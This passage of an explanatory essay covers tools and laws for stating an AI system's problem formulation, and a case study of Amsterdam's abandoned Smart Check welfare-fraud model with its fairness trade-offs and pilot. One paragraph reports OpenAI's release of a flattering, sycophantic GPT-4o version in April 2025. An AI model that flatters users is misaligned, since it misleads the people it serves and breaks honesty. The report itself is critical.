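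None of the eight questions covers who is affected or who made the choice, and the method allows thin answers about purpose. In Enni and Assent's invented example project, the justification for the objective is "valuable task for a number of practical applications". They did not test the questions with developers.

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) addresses the earlier decision of whether a public agency should build an AI system at all. One motivating example is a fraud detector at Michigan's unemployment agency that wrongly flagged more than 90 per cent of its cases. The agency realised this only after using the system for more than two years. Over eight months, the researchers worked with 32 people from four American agencies and three community groups, including advocates for parents whom the child-welfare system had harmed. They produced 132 questions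 about goals, social and legal matters, data and modelling constraints, and governance. Participants considered the questions critical and said that agencies don't routinely discuss them. The agencies were still planning pilots when the guidebook appeared, so there is evidence about what people want to discuss but not about whether those discussions improve decisions.

In both tools, the people who answer the questions also judge the answers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives the judging to outsiders, who interview the people involved, collect documents and grade each stage of the project. Problem formulation gets two grades, one for the process and one for the result.

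| Grade | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | No deliberate thought about how to turn the goal into a technical problem | Default choices that are probably wrong |
| 2. Basic | A few options, explored superficially | A deliberate choice with weak reasons |
| 3. Intermediate | Enough options, explored in some depth | Fair reasons, but no preliminary experiments |
| 4. Industry-leading | Enough options in great depth, with preliminary work before the decision | Clear reasons, supported by preliminary results |

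CarCorp's threshold of 500 would probably get a 2 for its result, because the choice was deliberate but rested on market lore and convenience. The scale is worse at catching a well-researched mistake. A company that carefully compared several targets for care management and kept total costs as its target could claim the top grade for process. Other rows cover harms and the involvement of affected people, so an assessor might still find the problem there.

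Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. The staff had built it under pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI, and one of them described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some of the early reasoning was lost when people left.

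Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method and mostly judged it comprehensive and usable. This is modest evidence. The researchers ran both pilots themselves, looking back at existing projects, and collected no data or performance results from either system. They interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one of the agency's staff doubted that such people would understand the questions at all. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the research centre that funded part of the work. The published rubric also contains an error that evidently went unnoticed in the tests. Read literally, it gives the top grade for use of stakeholders' input to a project that has incorporated none of it.

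Even so, the pilots revealed faults in the projects' purposes that no accuracy test would have detected, and the abandoned tool is a good reason to ask about purpose before building anything.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or determine eligibility for public benefits. The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or put their name on it, from *deployers*, who use it. Three of the Act's provisions come close to requiring parts of a problem statement.

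Article 10, in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a provider's data practices to address the relevant design choices and assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This includes the assumption that a proxy measures the intended construct. A provider that trains on medical costs as a measure of need, for example, would have to address the assumption that costs measure need.

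Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for and to describe the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, including those about the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It does not require the provider to record which targets it considered and rejected, or what evidence would show an assumption to be false.

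Article 27 applies to deployers that are public bodies or private companies providing public services, and to those that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system from the Annex III list, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must state which categories of people and groups are likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

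None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. According to the law firm COBALT, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates are as follows.

| System | The duties apply from |
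|---|---|
| High-risk because it is on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only once its design changes significantly |
| Already in use, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A bank that has used the same credit model since 2025 may therefore never have to write any of this down. Replacing the target variable would presumably count as a significant change, since few changes to a model would be larger.

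The Omnibus simplified the paperwork but did not change the paragraph on data assumptions. Small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. Deployers may reuse parts of the data protection assessment they already have to write, and the Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for the fundamental-rights assessment. The wording of these forms will matter a lot, because a box labelled "assumptions" will draw the same kind of vague answers that practitioners gave Mothilal's team.

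Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would define compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as finished, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

The people a system affects will see little of what the Act makes companies write. Technical documentation goes to regulators. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can also obtain it through the market regulator when they need it for their work. Public authorities must enter a summary of their fundamental-rights assessment in an EU database, most of which is public, but an applicant refused by a private bank gets no access to the bank's assessment.

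### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. One of its four functions, Map, covers problem formulation. A team establishes the system's purpose and setting, records its assumptions, compares expected benefits and costs with a benchmark, and describes the likely effects on individuals, groups and society. Map also includes *construct validation*, checking that a measure captures what it is supposed to. After completing Map, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

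ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and societies. It covers when to do and repeat an assessment, who is responsible for it, who approves it, and what to record about the system's purpose, data, model, interested parties, benefits and harms.

Map gives more guidance than ISO/IEC 42005 on whether the target measures the right thing and whether to build the system at all. ISO/IEC 42005 gives more on who signs the document and what reopens it, which correspond to the last two fields of the template. A team could use Map to draft a problem statement and ISO/IEC 42005 to manage it. Neither gives outsiders a right to read the result or receive an answer, and ISO charges for copies of the standard.

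### Objecting to a decision and objecting to the formulation

Suppose a patient falls below the cost cutoff for a hospital's care programme because she struggles to get appointments. She appeals, and a reviewer carefully checks her bills and confirms the total. The decision stands because it is correct under the hospital's rules. But she objects to the hospital using cost as the target, which the reviewer has no power to change.

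Giving reviewers more discretion helps only those who appeal. If the target wrongly excludes 1,000 patients and 50 appeal, half of them successfully, 975 still have no place. An organisation therefore needs two procedures.

| | One decision | The formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical objection | "That unpaid bill isn't mine" | "Your score ignores my housing voucher" |
| Who may object | The person concerned, or a representative | Anyone affected, including people who never applied, and groups that speak for them |
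| When | After the decision | Before development, at every revision, and whenever a trigger occurs |
| Who must answer | A reviewer who can reverse the decision | The named person who can change the target |
| Possible result | A different outcome for one person | A new target or cutoff, and a review of earlier decisions |

Existing rights mostly concern the first column. The EU's data protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It also lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a regulator, but choosing a poor target is not in itself a breach.

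*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, describes how an AI system can stay open to dispute throughout its life. Some of the features it recommends serve individuals, such as explanations and a way to request human review. Others are suited to challenging the problem formulation, such as tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. For the development process, the paper recommends third-party oversight and *agonistic* methods, which treat disagreement as legitimate and don't press everyone towards consensus. The paper derives its recommendations from earlier research, so they still need testing in practice.

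The two procedures should be connected. If the hospital records the reason for every appeal, it can see when a reason recurs and treat that as an objection to the target. The Dutch city in de Troya's study seems to have lacked this connection. A fixed number of complaints is a crude trigger, though, because the people with the least access to care are probably the least likely to appeal. A single well-argued objection from the local clinic should be enough to reopen the statement.

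Answering an objection takes more than a polite letter. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends agreeing in advance on the scope and authority of a deliberation, the standards of evidence, and what happens if it breaks down. Participants also agree on working definitions and keep a log of arguments, judgements and counter-judgements. For the hospital, an entry in such a log might read:

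> In March, a patients' group objected that counting conditions ignores pain. We accept this in part. We have no reliable record of pain, so we will keep the target for now, let doctors refer patients directly, and test a pain questionnaire by September.

The patients' group can hold the hospital to the September date. It can also dispute the claim about records if its members have been filling in pain scales at every visit.

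Some people with reason to object don't yet know they have anything in common. Two tenants turned down by different landlords, for example, may not know that the same score led to both refusals. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022) treats the formation of a public as part of participation in contentious policy areas, alongside pluralism and deliberation. In practice, an organisation would have to tell people that a score exists and put them in touch with groups that can argue on their behalf. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation has issued preliminary guidance to help city agencies involve the public in their work on AI.

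### Published rules for AI assistants

A general-purpose assistant has no single target variable for users to dispute, but some developers publish a description of how they want it to behave. OpenAI has published its *Model Spec* since 2024, and Anthropic has a similar document that it calls a constitution. Both documents set out, for example, whose instructions the assistant should follow when a company and its customer want different things.

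Outsiders can use such a document to argue that the assistant broke the rules. The *Model Spec* already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, so critics could hold the company to its own standard. They can also argue that the rules themselves are wrong. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with the *Model Spec*, and changed some passages where the two differed.

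OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, and no user is entitled to a reply. The documents also leave a lot open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers gave twelve leading models requests that set one principle against another. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases, and the researchers traced many of these to principles that conflict or are too vague to settle the matter. Publishing the rules at least lets people find such conflicts, which they can't do with the preferences of anonymous raters.

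### Does writing it down change what people do?

Developers seem to notice more problems when they have better documentation. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while they worked with a problematic dataset. Those who also received a *datasheet*, a structured description of the data's origin and contents, recognised the ethical problems more readily. The study was small, and recognising a problem is only the first step towards fixing it.

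A document can also have no visible effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their field. Some were told to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and their choices did not differ detectably from those of the control group. This result may not carry over to problem statements, because the code is a set of general principles written by other people, whereas a problem statement records a team's own commitments on a particular project. It is still some evidence that reading about values is not enough to change people's decisions.

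Enni and Assent compare their written answers to *preregistration*, in which scientists publish their plan before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Around that year, researchers began to register their main outcome publicly in advance, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found a benefit. Other things changed over those decades, so the whole drop can't be attributed to registration. But registration plausibly caused much of it, because researchers could no longer present whichever outcome had turned out well as the main one.

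Unlike most AI documentation, registration records a commitment before the result is known and lets outsiders compare the two. A problem statement can do the same if the team dates it, publishes it and keeps the old versions. It won't constrain every choice that affects the conclusion, since AI agents with a fixed estimand still reached opposite conclusions through their other choices. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gives some teams the template and others an ordinary project brief, then has independent judges compare the targets they choose.

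### Box-ticking, secrecy and cost

Critics of documentation have good grounds for expecting companies to fill in forms and change nothing. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 *model cards*, the standard descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. Kim and colleagues report an earlier finding that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI come with no evidence that they are usable or effective. They also worry that firms will use assurance itself for show.

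A legal requirement does not solve this on its own. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law leaves employers to judge whether their tool is covered, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit means that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

The best protection against box-ticking is to include claims that can publicly be proved wrong, each with a date and a result that would refute it, rather than a general paragraph on "fairness considerations". Readers can also ask for one thing the team changed because of the statement. If the team completed every field and changed nothing, it was either right from the start or didn't take the exercise seriously, and readers should be able to tell which from the log of objections.

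Companies also object that a statement would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. This is a fair reason to withhold some inputs and weights, particularly in fraud detection, where a list of warning signs would show people what to avoid. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the target. For example, if a hospital assigns nurses to patients based on predicted chronic illness, patients who know this can't easily change their health to qualify. Where details must stay confidential, an independent assessor can examine them and publish the conclusions.

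Being open about the target isn't enough either. People knew that care-management software predicted costs, but nobody had published the claim that costs reflect need equally well for all patients, together with a test that could refute it.

The effort required is the hardest objection to answer in general, because how much is justified depends on what is at stake. At five minutes each, the guidebook's 132 questions would take 11 hours, and each additional participant would add another 11 hours of staff time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only provided more time, with changes that are "more cosmetic than real". One expert told Kim and colleagues that he or she could not imagine any past employer submitting to assurance by outsiders. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) points out that practitioners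 often need help persuading their managers to give them time for such work, and that few toolkits provide this help.

A short statement takes much less work than these. Eight people spending half a day on the template would use about 32 hours, whereas CarCorp spent months on a model that barely beat chance. A team that sorts its own support tickets could reasonably write only three lines. For a system that affects people's health, homes or children, 32 hours is a small part of the budget, and the larger expense is the screening or lottery that tests the causal claims. Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can afford only one outside review should have it at the start, while the team can still drop the project cheaply.

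## A full test: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city documented its reasoning, consulted welfare recipients, tried the model on real applications and then abandoned it. When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city sent them at once. It also ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law stopped it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows.

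Amsterdam had reason to be open after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### From preventing debt to "investigation-worthy"

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes MIT Technology Review's article from a joint journalistic investigation with the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Trouw's own article, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025),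 describes the purpose of the checks as keeping people out of debt. Such debt arises because people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected that this would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The plan depended on two causal claims:

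better screening → fewer needless investigations

better screening → more errors caught before payment → less debt

The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Someone had already suspected each of these people, so the model learned which suspicions had proved justified, and the city then used it to screen all applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

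The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

### Choosing which mistakes to equalise

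The city had to decide what would count as treating groups equally. Lighthouse Reports compared four measures for the original model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | People flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
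| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm people and it wanted every group to bear the same burden.

This is a clear value judgement, and some applicants could reasonably reject it. The figures in the table imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch group and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch group had the label "investigation-worthy", which leaves 53 and 40 per cent with nothing to investigate. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14 per cent of each whole group, which satisfies the city's measure. It then flags 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate might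 well prefer a measure that equalises these last two percentages, the false positive rates.

### Correcting for nationality

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Its experts re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model.

| Screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
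|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The third row shows the effect of *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the records label 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as investigation-worthy. If those 40 count as 1.25 people each and those 60 as 0.83, while the other 60 Western applicants count as 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, the rate becomes 50 per cent in both groups. This is a sensible correction if past investigators were too ready to find fault with non-Western applicants. If the groups really did differ, it trains the model on false rates, and the labels can't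 show which is the case.

The city corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

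Reweighting also widened the gap in the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. This resulted from the particular correction used and was not mathematically inevitable. The city's own measure is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate (34.6 × 0.396 = 13.7), so a model that equalised both would also equalise the city's measure. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it presents such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. A trade-off is guaranteed between the first, third and fourth measures in the table, because a model that makes any wrong flags can't equalise all three when groups differ in how many applications need investigation.

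### What the pilot tested

In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated most groups more equally than the existing process, judged applications better than staff and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications.

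The number of investigations went up, and the share that found a problem hardly changed. The cutoff of 0.56 explains much of the increase. If half the training cases are investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7 per cent of real applications are, and nothing else differs, multiplying those odds by 7/93 lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. For a flag to mean a 56 per cent chance in practice, the cutoff would have had to be about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the cutoff.

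The change in bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. If the pilot had screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, it would have wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women than men. A gap at least this large would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

The pilot was also a weak test of the first causal claim. Lighthouse Reports says the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with over the same period. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. The register entry may explain the discrepancy. It describes an employee checking the applications the model had flagged, which is not an independent screening of all applications.

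Assigning applications at random to the model or a caseworker would have been better, although 1,600 applications would still have been too few. If each method flagged 7 per cent of its half, each would have led to 56 investigations. If about half of those found a problem, the difference between the two success rates would have had a margin of error of almost 19 percentage points. A 20 per cent improvement, from 50 to 60 per cent, would have fallen within that margin. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which at the same pace would have reduced the margin to about 9 points.

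The city judged the pilot on bias and on how well the model found applications worth investigating. Neither criterion tested the second claim, that better screening would keep people out of debt.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". De Koning was more cautious, explaining that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating.

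### The objection to scoring applicants at all

Amsterdam's Participation Council had asked the city to stop work on Smart Check long before the pilot. The council had 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates, and could only advise. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, and the city dropped some variables, including age, in response to its comments. Two further meetings did not persuade the members, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They called it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

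The city and the council meant different things by "proportionality". In the register entry, the city argued that the model was proportionate because it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations than caseworkers did. The council was comparing the screening of every applicant with the small amount of fraud there was to find. Of 100 applicants, about 3 commit fraud and caseworkers flag about 7. A better model might bring the 7 closer to 3, but it would still score the 97 or so who commit no fraud. The 3 per cent figure leaves out honest mistakes, which Smart Check was also meant to find, so the share of applications worth checking may be higher.

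The Oracle Test separates this objection from the technical failures. If Smart Check had predicted perfectly which applications contained errors, it would have produced no false flags and its cutoff would have needed no adjustment. The council could still have objected that the city was treating everyone who asked for help as a suspect. More data could have shown whether the bias was real, but whether the city should score applicants required a political decision.

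De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. Their distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises research in which benefit recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions less than other people expected them to, and a hypothetical right of appeal made little difference. The letter also gave a reason and a figure, and the city could have answered both regardless of how its writers felt.

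The elected city council could have taken the political decision, but it heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

### Two readings of the outcome

On one reading, the process worked. The city tested the model where it could do no harm, found a bias and tried to correct it. It then ran a short trial and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Because Amsterdam had stated its target, features and fairness measure, outsiders could calculate other fairness measures and discover the problem with parents.

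The other reading is that the city started with the wrong question. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

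The first reading is right about the model but too favourable to the process. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because of its bias, so the council got the outcome it wanted without getting an answer to its objection. If the results had been good, the city would presumably have kept using the model despite that objection.

Stopping didn't make the screening fair either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. This is also a problem for the second reading, because the city must still decide whom to investigate if it rejects scores. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which avoided biased selection but intruded on everyone. Random checks would give everyone the same chance of being investigated, but at a fraud rate of 3 per cent, 97 of every 100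 checks would be on people who had committed no fraud.

### After the pilot

The city has since considered random checks for another purpose, to see whether bias plays a role. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, announces a pilot that would add random checks to those based on signals. The random checks would provide investigations of people nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. An earlier draft includes a note about possibly citing the analysis of the Smart Check pilot, but the later one doesn't mention that analysis. As of June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases several times.

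The letter also describes a welfare application as a request for help and promises less emphasis on checking whether the application is lawful. That is closer to what the Participation Council had asked for. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

The public record is less open than the project was. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it judges applications better than staff, and does not mention the pilot's results. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* presents the project as an example of participation in which the council gave "valuable input", but omits that the council wanted the project stopped.

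Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink stopped the project (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The official reason was an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly, and the decision doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) set up a replacement with six to twelve members appointed by the city's executive. Members of the old council can't join, on the grounds that other people should get a turn. The new council may advise on projects without being asked, and the executive must explicitly consider any advice that arrives on time but can still go ahead with a project the council opposes.
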